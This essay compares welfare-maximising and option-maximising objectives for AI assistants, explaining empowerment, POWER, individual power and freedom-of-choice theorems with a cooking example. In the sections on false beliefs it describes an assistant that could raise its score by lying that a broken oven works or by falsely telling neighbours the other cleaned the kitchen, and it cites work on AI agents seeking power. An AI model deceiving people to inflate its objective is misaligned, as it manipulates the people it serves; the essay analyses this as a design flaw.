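# Maximising people's options instead of their welfare as an objective for AI agents

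## Welfare and options as two aims for an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective set by its builders. If the agent's job is to help someone, the obvious objective is that person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. Some researchers propose that the agent should instead increase what people are able to do and let them decide which options to take.

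A household assistant might manage food for a woman who lives alone, earns little and cooks badly. If its designers built it to raise her welfare, it would estimate which diet is best for her, order the groceries and plan the meals. If she kept eating crisps at midnight, it would have a reason to stop buying them. If the designers built it to widen her options, it would teach her a dozen dishes, find a cheaper market, arrange the repair of her broken oven and let her choose what to eat. If she then used the oven to cook frozen chips every night, the assistant's score would not change.

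The two assistants would often do the same things. Cooking lessons, for example, probably improve her diet and also give her more options. The assistants would act differently when she would use a new option badly, or when she would be better off with one option fewer.

An option is an outcome a person could bring about, given her abilities, her resources and what other people will do. A recipe gives her no option if she cannot follow it or cannot afford the ingredients. An option-maximising objective scores an agent by how many outcomes people can reach, regardless of which ones they get.

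### What welfare might consist in

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Most of them sort the answers into three families of theory, a scheme from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes this scheme to argue for a more expansive one.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist's assistant would serve whatever gives the woman the most pleasure after subtracting the pain of any illness that follows. The best-known objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* presents it, is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she valued most without her knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. If he was right, people's lives can go better or worse in ways they never feel.

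On desire theories, welfare is the fulfilment of a person's desires. Economists adopted this view because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices reveal preferences. It suits software for the same reason, since software can observe what people choose. Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. Taking it adds fulfilled desires to the addict's life, yet nobody has a reason to start. Defenders reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only what a person would want if she knew all the facts. Neither reply rules out John Rawls's case of a brilliant, fully informed mathematician who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

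Objective list theorists say that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people in a way that does not reduce to pleasure or desire. Critics call this view elitist. Some defenders include autonomy on the list. On their version, having a say over one's own dinner is part of one's welfare, so the aims of promoting welfare and expanding options overlap.

None of these theories settles what an agent may do to a person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could hold a highly élitist view of welfare and still forbid all interference with people for their own good. So a designer can believe there is a right answer about the woman's diet and still not want the assistant to act on it. The case for options does not require scepticism about welfare, although the two often go together.

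### Estimating what a person wants

Either assistant needs a formal model of its surroundings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the standard one. A state $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment, including what is in the fridge, how much money is left and which dishes the woman can cook. An action $a$ is something a person or machine can do in that state, and a transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. An agent that maximises reward looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

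In this model, the reward function $R$ represents welfare, or at least what the person wants. The woman's options are the states she can reach, which depend on her actions and on $T$, so we can work them out without specifying $R$.

An agent that pursues welfare needs the person's reward function $R$, but people are bad at stating their objectives exactly. Reward inference, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, aims to estimate $R$ from behaviour. The usual method assumes that the person acts optimally, except perhaps for random mistakes, and searches for rewards that would explain her actions.

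*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in having a robot learn only by watching a person. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward. The second is that a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she has no need to show the robot where she keeps the spare packet.

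Their remedy was a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human and the robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ encodes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$ and revises it as the human acts.

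Their office-supplies example shows why the human then has a reason to teach. She moves first and can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot moves second and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. In this example $\theta$ is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with all values of $\theta$ equally likely, and assumes she is acting only for herself, then estimates $\theta$ at 0.75 on average and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

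*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still sets up the game this way, with an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the game to the harder case of several people who want different things, and who may therefore gain by misleading the robot about what they want.

It is hard for a robot to infer what even one honest person wants from their behaviour, because people choose imperfectly. Their attention, knowledge and self-control are limited, a condition that economists call bounded rationality. The robot therefore also has to know how a person's wants lead to their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann represent that link as a planner $p$, a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. They prove that even a robot that knows $\pi$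 perfectly cannot recover both $p$ and $R$, since for any policy and any reward function there is some planner that connects them. A woman who eats crisps at midnight might want crisps, she might hate them and always do what she wants least, or she might want nothing at all and eat mechanically.

One might hope to discard the silly explanations as needlessly complicated. The main result of the paper is that this fails too. A short program can construct each of the three from the observed policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations on offer, whereas a realistic account of someone's biases is long. And if one takes the realistic account and reverses the sign of both planner and reward, the result predicts exactly the same behaviour at about the same length. (These claims about simplicity are only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the language it is in.)

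Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs some assumptions about rationality or reward that observation cannot supply, but they note that people evidently share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Any friend of the woman could rule out the theory that she hates crisps and is perverse. The problem is more serious where her friends would disagree, for instance over whether she is weak-willed or simply prefers crisps to the prospect of living to ninety.

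People's wants also change, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\theta$ as static. Tastes shift with age and illness, and an assistant that cooks for someone every day will shift them too. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give this as one of their reasons for abandoning the approach. They say that assistance games require a true utility function that exists and is identifiable, and they cite work arguing that human goals are changing and non-identifiable. Requiring identifiability seems to me too strong a reading of the framework, because a robot can stay unsure and still act sensibly, as the stationery robot does when it makes 50 of each. But the framework does need $\theta$ to exist and, in the standard definition, to stay fixed.

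The agent that Heitzig and Potham propose forms no beliefs about people's actual goals. It considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how reliably a person could attain each. To do this, it needs a model of how the person would behave if they had a given goal, which is roughly what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Behaviour alone determines neither the planner nor the reward, so an agent of this kind avoids having to infer the reward but still has to infer the planner.

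### Why someone would aim at options

Option-maximising objectives are meant to let an agent help people without knowing what they value. Part of the motive is humility. A designer who builds hedonism into an assistant relies on a disputed theory of welfare, whereas being able to cook is of some use to a person on nearly any theory.

A second motive is to avoid paternalism, which is interfering with people against their will for their own good. The classic objection to paternalism, which *Why Libertarians Should Take Paternalism Seriously* traces to John Stuart Mill, is that people know their own good better than anyone else does. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly disputes this with evidence from psychology and behavioural economics. She argues that people reason so badly that their free choices often defeat their own goals, and that a government that prevented some of those choices would help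 them get what they want. Her argument concerns only the means and leaves the goals to the person. *Internal and External Paternalism* similarly distinguishes overriding someone by a standard that belongs to her own point of view from overriding her by a wholly external one. An assistant that hides the crisps because the woman keeps saying she wants to lose weight is overriding her by her own standard. A defender of welfare can reasonably say that reward inference, done well, would also keep to people's own standards.

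The remaining motive for maximising options is to let people change their minds later, which they can do if they can still reach many different outcomes. Value lock-in, the permanent fixing of one set of values, would prevent this, and it can happen without anyone intending it. An assistant that learned the woman's tastes when she was thirty may, by the time she is fifty, be serving tastes that it did much to shape. If powerful systems acted on one estimate of the good for millions of people, and nobody could easily alter those systems, one group's outlook or a mistake might prevail for a very long time.

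Maximising people's options still involves judgements about what is good for them. The objective assumes that having choices is valuable, and its designer must decide which differences between outcomes are meaningful enough to count. A household assistant that maximises options would be a nuisance to a woman who wants to enter a convent and own nothing.

### Being left alone and being able to act

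The dispute has a precedent in political philosophy. Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes negative liberty, the area within which a person can act without interference from others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master, so that one's decisions depend on oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a driver who turns left and then right through empty streets. Nobody stops her from going another way, but she is a smoker desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes. She is about to miss a train she cares about, and she wishes she did not have the craving. A measure that only counted the roads open to her would rate her as fully free, even though she lacks positive liberty.

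Berlin distrusted attempts to repair this on the driver's behalf. He warned that a ruler who separates a person's rational "real" self from her actual wants can ignore those wants, or even torture her, in the name of that real self. He accepted that coercing someone for her own good may sometimes benefit her, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that she has thereby chosen it herself. The same distinction applies to machines. An assistant that empties the crisp cupboard has overruled the woman. If its designers add that it merely carried out her true preferences, which they inferred by dismissing her behaviour as bias, they are making the claim that Berlin objected to.

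Negative liberty is also incomplete, because a person may be free to do something but lack the means to do it. Formal freedom is the absence of interference by others, while effective freedom also requires the means to act. *An Explanation of the Formal-Substantive Freedom Distinction (and Why it Matters)* (Sweet, 2022) ties formal freedom to legal permission and calls effective freedom "substantive". Sweet gives the example of a man who has every right to read political books and a library that holds them, but was never taught to read. Sweet is answering the philosopher Ian Carter, who doubts that the distinction is coherent or useful.

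The line between lacking liberty and lacking an ability is hardest to draw in cases of poverty. Berlin held that a man too poor to buy bread lacks liberty only if other people's arrangements keep him poor; otherwise he has an incapacity, like lameness. Many later theorists of negative liberty disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If someone without money tries to carry a jacket out of a shop, the shopkeeper or the police will probably stop her, which is interference in the ordinary sense.

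An agent that counts options doesn't have to settle this argument, because a person's options depend on abilities and resources as well as on other people. The broken oven, the lack of money and the landlord's ban on cooking all prevent the woman from making the same dinners, so the agent has the same reason to remedy each. This is convenient for designers, but it will seem a defect to anyone who thinks, as Berlin did, that being stopped by other people is a different kind of misfortune from being unable.

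Whether options are a good aim depends partly on whether anyone can measure them. Berlin thought that counting a person's possibilities could "never be more than impressionistic". Computer scientists have since proposed exact formulas, such as empowerment, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into later states of the world. But people who have more options by such a measure may not have better lives. If liberty is worth having for itself, and not only as a necessary condition of a good life, an agent might be right to widen options even when this improves nobody's welfare. Berlin also conceded that freedom is not everyone's most urgent need. He wrote that offering political rights to people who are underfed, ill and illiterate mocks their condition, so defenders of options have to show that their agent would bring such people food and medicine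 first.

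## Measuring the options open to a person

Computer scientists have proposed formulas for measuring a person's options. Each formula takes a model of her situation, which gives the probability of every result for every action, and returns a single number. Some also need a record of her behaviour or a list of goals she might have.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for animals and robots that have no particular task. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani use a corkscrew to illustrate the idea. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and they reach this view without imagining every possible future with and without it. Being prepared is useful for most purposes, and empowerment is an attempt to measure preparedness without specifying a purpose.

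The definition comes from information theory, which starts from a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If a result $S$ takes the value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely results have an entropy of 2 bits. Now let $A$ be the action that someone takes. The conditional entropy $H(S\mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about the result that remains once we know the action. The mutual information between action and result is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty:

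$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A).$$

Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Someone who always presses the same button gives us nothing to learn from her choice of button, even if the other buttons would do something different. Empowerment is therefore the largest mutual information that any probability distribution over the actions would give:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

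Engineers call this quantity channel capacity, the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably. Here the channel's input is a person's actions and its output is what happens afterwards. The distribution over actions that achieves the maximum is used only to score the situation, and the person doesn't have to act according to it.

Suppose that the woman who cooks badly is given a machine with four buttons that makes dinner. If each button always produces a different dish, the button determines the dish, so $H(S\mid A)$ is 0. The mutual information then equals $H(S)$, which is greatest when all four dishes are equally likely, so her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the buttons produce the same dish, she can get only three different dishes, and her empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. (Pressing all four buttons equally often would give only 1.5 bits,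 because the duplicated dish would come up half the time. She reaches the maximum by pressing each of the two duplicate buttons half as often as each of the others.) If the machine produces a random dish whichever button she presses, her choice has no effect on the dish and her empowerment is 0.

Partial control falls in between. If a machine with two buttons and two dishes mixes up the buttons one time in ten, it gives her 0.53 bits instead of 1.

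Most of what a person can do takes more than one action. To cover longer plans, $n$-step empowerment treats each sequence of $n$ actions as a single action and looks at the state that follows. Klyubin and his colleagues tried this in a ten-by-ten maze, where an agent could move in four directions or stand still. Salge and colleagues report that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst squares, from which the agent could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it could reach 46.

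The choice of $n$ matters a great deal. With one step, an agent in a cell with walls just beyond the neighbouring squares scores the same as an agent in an open field. An assistant that used too short a horizon would therefore have no reason to let someone out of a small room. With a hundred steps, an agent could reach any square of the maze from any other, so every square would score the same.

Designers also have to decide which features of the result to include. In the original definition, $S$ is what the agent can sense, so *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) counts only information that is "both actionable and perceivable". In one of Klyubin's experiments, an agent that could push a box had higher empowerment near the box only if it could perceive it, although its actions had the same effects either way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior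 in Groups* (2026) makes the designer's choice explicit with a matrix that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

### Counting reachable states

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the person can tell apart, so a helper can count those results without using information theory. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes a helper that tries to maximise the number of states another agent can reach in its future, for example by opening a door for it.

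A plain count and empowerment rank situations identically when every action has a certain outcome, but they rank the machine that serves a random dish differently. Pressing a button on that machine could produce any of four dishes, so a count of all possible outcomes is four, the same as for the machine with four working buttons. Anyone who counts states in an uncertain world therefore needs a rule for how reliably a person must be able to bring about a state before it counts.

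### What a person does with her options

Empowerment describes the best use that someone could make of her actions as a channel. Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximisation and compute the mutual information for the way the person actually behaves. They call the result effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

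Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a_t^H$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, with near futures more likely than distant ones. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to control that comes later. Part of the reason for the change is practical, since an assistant's designers can record what a person does but not what she would do if she were more skilled.

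The difference is large for people with settled habits. If the woman presses all four buttons equally often, her effective empowerment over one dinner is 2 bits. If she presses one button 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, it is 1.36 bits. If she has porridge every night because she loves porridge, it falls to 0. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the general point that someone who pursues a given goal without randomness generates no information of this kind, since only variation in her actions counts.

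Effective empowerment would also be high if the person had no idea what she was doing. Someone who presses buttons at random scores the full 2 bits, the same as someone whose tastes vary evenly from day to day and who gets what she wants each time. On the other hand, the measure gives an assistant no credit for options the person never uses, and one might well prefer an assistant that repairs the oven she bakes in every week to one that installs a second oven she will never switch on.

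### The average value of a situation

The measures so far don't involve goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) defines one that does, called POWER. It is essentially the best total reward attainable from a state, averaged over many possible goals, each represented by a reward function. The paper studies whether AI agents would tend to gain power for themselves, but one can compute the same kind of average for a person.

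Suppose each dish is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the woman, with every amount equally likely and the dishes independent. If she picks the dish she values most, it is worth 0.5 on average when there is only one dish, 0.67 when there are two, 0.75 when there are three and 0.80 when there are four. Each further option adds less, because it is less likely to be the one she wants most.

A random dish also has an average value of 0.5, so this measure gives the same score to a person whose dinner is chosen by lottery and a person who gets the same dinner every night. The scores also depend on the distribution of rewards, which somebody has to choose. POWER assumes that the person would pursue each goal as well as possible, although Turner and colleagues also define a version for suboptimal behaviour in an appendix.

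### Individual power

The measure that Heitzig and Potham designed for their agent also starts from possible goals, but it does not assume that the person pursues them perfectly. A goal $g$ in their model is a set of states in which the goal counts as attained, such as all the states in which there is fresh bread on the table. Their goal-attainment capability $C$ for person $h$ in state $s$ is

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } g \text{ and nothing more can happen},\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

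where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In other words, $C$ is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. If the woman would get her bread after two steps with probability 0.8, and otherwise never, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, then $C$ is $0.9^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.65$. Heitzig and Potham took the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, though Sen means by a capability a real opportunity to do something that a person has reason to value, and the formula does not ask whether she has reason to value bread.

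Heitzig and Potham support the formula with six axioms. Capability should depend only on the probabilities of the various courses of events, averaging over what other people might want. It should be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, one if she has already attained it, and less than one otherwise. Until she attains it, her capability now should depend only on how capable she is likely to be at the next step, and it should rise continuously as those prospects improve. Under the last axiom, independence, a prospect common to two situations should make no difference to which ranks higher. The axioms do not fully determine the formula, because they leave open how to transform the probabilities at each step, and Heitzig and Potham say that they chose the simplest form.

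The next step combines the capabilities for all the goals into one number, $I_h$, which they call individual power. (This is a different quantity from the mutual information $I(A;S)$.) Here the axioms do most of the work:

- The names of the goals don't matter, only how attainable they are.
- Power rises continuously with the capability for each goal.
- If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it makes no difference to which situation ranks higher.
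- Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which of two situations ranks higher.
- If a person's life falls into two parts that don't affect each other, her power is the sum of her power in each part.

By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, the first four conditions imply that the measure must transform each capability with some function $f$, where $f(0)=0$, add up the results and transform the total. The fifth makes $f$ curve upwards, so that a gain in a high capability outweighs an equal loss in a low one. The sixth limits $f$ to positive powers, negative powers and the logarithm. Negative powers and the logarithm are undefined at zero, and the capability for some goals is zero, so $f(x)$ must be proportional to $x^\zeta$, with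 an exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) greater than 1.

The seventh condition fixes the final transformation. Suppose that the capabilities in one part of her life are $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and those in the other part are $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and that her capability for attaining a pair of goals is the product of the two. Then the sum over all pairs factorises:

$$\sum_{i,j}(x_i y_j)^\zeta = \Big(\sum_i x_i^\zeta\Big)\Big(\sum_j y_j^\zeta\Big).$$

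A logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^\zeta.$$

Multiplying the capabilities is exact only without discounting. If two goals are each certain to come about in one step, each has a capability of $\gamma_h$, and so does the pair, but the product is $\gamma_h^2$. I think this is a minor flaw in the derivation, since it does not affect the use of the formula and disappears in the one-step examples below, where $\gamma_h$ can be set to 1.

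If someone can choose with certainty among $k$ goals, her individual power is $\log_2 k$, the same as her empowerment. The exponent $\zeta$ matters when she can't be certain of attaining a goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With two certain outcomes and $\zeta = 2$, the sum is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so power is 1 bit. With two coin tosses, each of which decides between two further outcomes, the person can aim for any of four goals but will attain it only half the time. The sum is then $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, so power is 0 bits. If $\zeta$ were 1, both sums would be 2, so power would be 1 bit in both situations.

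The argument for setting $\zeta$ to 2 is based on symmetry. If a person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes at will, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits. If the same outcome happens whatever she does, her power is 0. If all $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, chance determines the outcome as fully as she did in the first case, so Heitzig and Potham suggest that her power should be $-\log_2 k$. Only $\zeta = 2$ gives that value. The argument isn't based on any facts about people, who may differ in how much they mind unreliability.

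The table shows the measures for single choices involving at most four dishes. It leaves out effective empowerment, which depends on how she uses the buttons, and it treats each dish as a possible goal.

| What the buttons do | Empowerment (bits) | Dishes that might result | Average best value | Individual power, $\zeta=2$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four dishes | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
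| Two buttons, two dishes | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Two buttons, each tossing a coin between two different dishes | 1 | 4 | 0.62 | 0 |
| The same dish every time | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A random dish out of four every time | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | −2 |

The value is negative here only because the starting point is not a goal. In the full definition, every state belongs to at least one possible goal, so a person has always attained some goal and her power can't fall below zero.

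The measure seems to me most doubtful in the third and fourth rows. Individual power with $\zeta = 2$ gives the same score to a woman who can choose which coin to toss and a woman who gets porridge whatever she presses, though only the first has any control over her dinner. An exponent closer to 1 would still favour reliability but would score the first woman higher.

### Influence over things nobody wants

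Individual power and empowerment can conflict much more sharply than this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways in which a robot might set up someone's surroundings for three steps. She has four possible goals. In one arrangement, the robot blocks all of them but gives her a board of seven switches that do nothing except stay where she puts them. At each step she can flip any one switch or leave the board alone, so she has eight options and her empowerment over three steps is $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. In the other, the board is frozen and she can attain any one of the four goals with certainty. She can do so at any of the three steps or not at all, which makes 13 possible courses of events and an empowerment of about 3.7 bits.

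A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. Adding more switches, or more time to flip them, widens the gap without limit. Heitzig, one of the inventors of individual power, and his colleagues built this example to make empowerment fail. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and real surroundings contain many details that people could change but don't want to. Individual power avoids the mistake only because someone wrote a list of goals that leaves out the switches.

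To see what happens without a trap, they also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and there were five possible outcomes, all of which counted as goals. The rank correlation between empowerment and individual power (with $\zeta = 1$) averaged 0.58, so the two measures put about four in five pairs of states in the same order. They point out that the setting favoured agreement because nothing in it was irrelevant to every goal.

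### Errors, habits and other people

Empowerment depends only on the best use a person could make of the available actions, so it is the same for a careful person and a careless one. POWER in its standard form also assumes perfect choice. Individual power is based on a model of how people really behave, so it falls when they make mistakes. In the sample model that Heitzig and Potham describe, people act partly out of habit and partly by deliberate choice, and when they choose deliberately they are more likely to pick better actions than worse ones.

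Suppose that when the woman looks for the button she wants, each wrong button attracts her one tenth as strongly as the right one. She then gets the right one 91 per cent of the time with two buttons, 56 per cent with nine and 9 per cent with a hundred. Her individual power at $\zeta = 2$ is highest with nine buttons, at 1.47 bits, compared with 0.73 bits with two and −0.25 with a hundred. Her empowerment with a hundred buttons would be 6.64 bits.

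This realism depends on the model being right. If the designer underestimates the woman's competence, the assistant will offer her fewer buttons than she could manage. Empowerment doesn't need a model of her competence, so it can't go wrong in this way. Effective empowerment needs only her recorded behaviour, but a recording doesn't show which presses were mistakes.

The measures treat other people as part of a person's surroundings and include their likely behaviour in the probabilities. Individual power averages over what the others might want, and its model of behaviour can include social norms and what people expect of one another. Salge and colleagues report that when two agents each try to raise their own empowerment, sometimes one can gain only at the other's expense and sometimes both end up highly empowered. None of these measures provides a way to weigh one person's options against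 another's.

### False beliefs about one's options

An agent has to calculate its own empowerment from its picture of the world. Salge and colleagues note that a poor picture will skew the result, so the agent can only estimate its actual empowerment. Relying on beliefs also makes deception possible. If an assistant's score depended on how many options the woman believes she has, it could raise the score by telling her that the broken oven works, because she would then count a dozen baked dishes that she can't make. Repairing the oven would raise the score by the same amount but cost more.

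Most of these definitions avoid this problem by computing the measure from the facts, but they then count options that she doesn't know she has. If the oven works but she believes it is broken, her belief stops her from baking about as effectively as a real fault would. Her empowerment still includes the baked dishes, so the assistant gains nothing by telling her the truth.

Some versions of empowerment reflect a person's ignorance. Suppose an oven has two unmarked knobs, one for the grill and one for the fan, and the grill knob is on the left in half of all kitchens and on the right in the other half. For someone who can't tell which knob is which, each starts the grill half the time, so her empowerment is 0. For someone who can tell, it is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues report a proof that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment in this sense, so an assistant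 that maximised it would have a reason to label the knobs.

An agent that maximises the mutual information between a person's knobs and their results would have no reason to label the knobs correctly. Swapping the labels leaves the mutual information unchanged, but a woman who trusts the labels will get the grill whenever she wants the fan. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals and a device that delivers the intended one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person intended. If someone rewires the device so that each goal produces the other's result, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants. A measure based on attainment detects the swap because her capability for both goals drops to zero.

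Heitzig and Potham handle beliefs by separating two estimates. The person's own estimate of her chances guides what she does, but her power depends only on the robot's estimate of what she would in fact attain by acting that way. This gives the right answer for both kinds of false belief about the oven. If she wrongly thinks that it works, she will put bread in it and fail, so the assistant gains nothing from her false belief. If she wrongly thinks that it is broken, telling her the truth makes new goals attainable. However, the designers would have to add her beliefs about the oven to the model of her behaviour, since the sample model specifies only beliefs about what other people and the robot will do.

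Even this arrangement can reward a lie that leads people to act in ways that help them attain more. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them with less power. For example, two neighbours who share a kitchen might each be willing to clean it only if she thinks the other does. An assistant could falsely tell each of them that the other cleaned it last week. Both would then clean it and be able to cook more, and their measured power would rise because their real options had increased. To discourage such lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding to the objective a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot itself predicts. The axioms for individual power do not require this penalty.

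## Counting options without judging their worth

When a person knows for certain what each action will lead to, empowerment and individual power both reduce to the logarithm of the number of outcomes she can choose among. That number doesn't depend on whether any of the outcomes is good, which suits designers who would rather not judge other people's lives. Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether such a neutral measure can credibly measure freedom.

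### A theorem about counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared menus. A menu is a finite set of options from which a person will get exactly one, the one she picks. They wanted to rank menus by the freedom of choice each offers, and they started from three axioms that sound harmless:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
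- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or taking it away again, never changes how they compare.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three. Under this ranking, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many options.

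The proof starts with indifference, which makes porridge alone tie with curry alone. Independence preserves this tie as we add soup to both menus, then bread, then anything else, so any two same-sized menus that differ in a single dish tie. We can turn any menu into any other of the same size by swapping one dish at a time, so all menus of the same size tie.

By strict monotonicity, porridge and curry together offer more freedom than porridge alone. Adding soup, bread and so on to both menus shows that one extra dish always increases freedom, however many dishes are already there. A menu of five therefore offers more freedom than any menu of four, because it contains a menu of four plus one more dish.

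Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, a sign that at least one of the axioms had to be rejected.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms in turn to find out which one the theorem depends on most. If a second option only has to leave freedom no lower, the only new ranking that becomes possible is the trivial one on which all menus tie. If independence also covers only adding options and not removing them, rankings that count up to some ceiling and then stop become possible. With a ceiling of three, a menu of three dishes ties with a menu of three hundred. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, so Foster concludes that indifference is the key axiom. He interprets the theorem as showing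 that if we know nothing that distinguishes one option from another, we can do little except count them.

The theorem assumes that people get exactly what they choose, so it doesn't cover the coin tosses and unreliable buttons on which the computer scientists' measures differ. When outcomes are certain, those measures rank situations by counting options, so they share whatever problems counting has.

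### Counting what people actually choose

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, proposed measuring the freedom of a set of alternatives by the entropy of the proportions in which people choose them. When $n$ options are equally popular, the entropy is $\log_2 n$, so the measure ranks sets by their number of options, as Pattanaik and Xu do. The entropy falls when most people pick the same option, however many others were available.

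Suppes used entropy to compare the freedom of American presidential elections. By popular vote, the freest were those of 1860 and 1912, each with four substantial candidates and an entropy of 1.87 bits. The least free, at 0.98 bits, was that of 1964, when Lyndon Johnson beat Barry Goldwater by 43 million votes to 27 million. He also compared two House of Commons votes on the corn laws, whose entropy rose from 0.81 bits in 1843 to 0.98 in 1846. Members could vote for or against both times, so the later vote counts as freer only because it was closer.

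For repeated choices, Suppes measured freedom by how uncertain a person's next choice is once we know her earlier ones. In an experiment in which 264 people repeatedly chose among eight soft drinks, this uncertainty was 1.85 bits per choice, out of a maximum of 3. For American car purchases, sorted into Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and foreign, it was 1.84 bits out of a maximum of 2. The two markets are therefore about equally free by this measure, although there were twice as many soft drinks as car categories.

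*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) argues for looking at behaviour and extends Suppes's measure to people who affect one another's results. The extended measure is the mutual information between what people do and what happens to them, and it equals Suppes's entropy when they have perfect control. Rommeswinkel's example is the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. The law did not oblige a black passenger to give up her seat to a white one, and she was physically able to refuse. But she risked arrest and the loss of her job if she refused, and only a handful of women ever did. A count of possible actions would include refusal as an option for every passenger, but a measure based on behaviour gives it little weight because hardly anyone dared to refuse.

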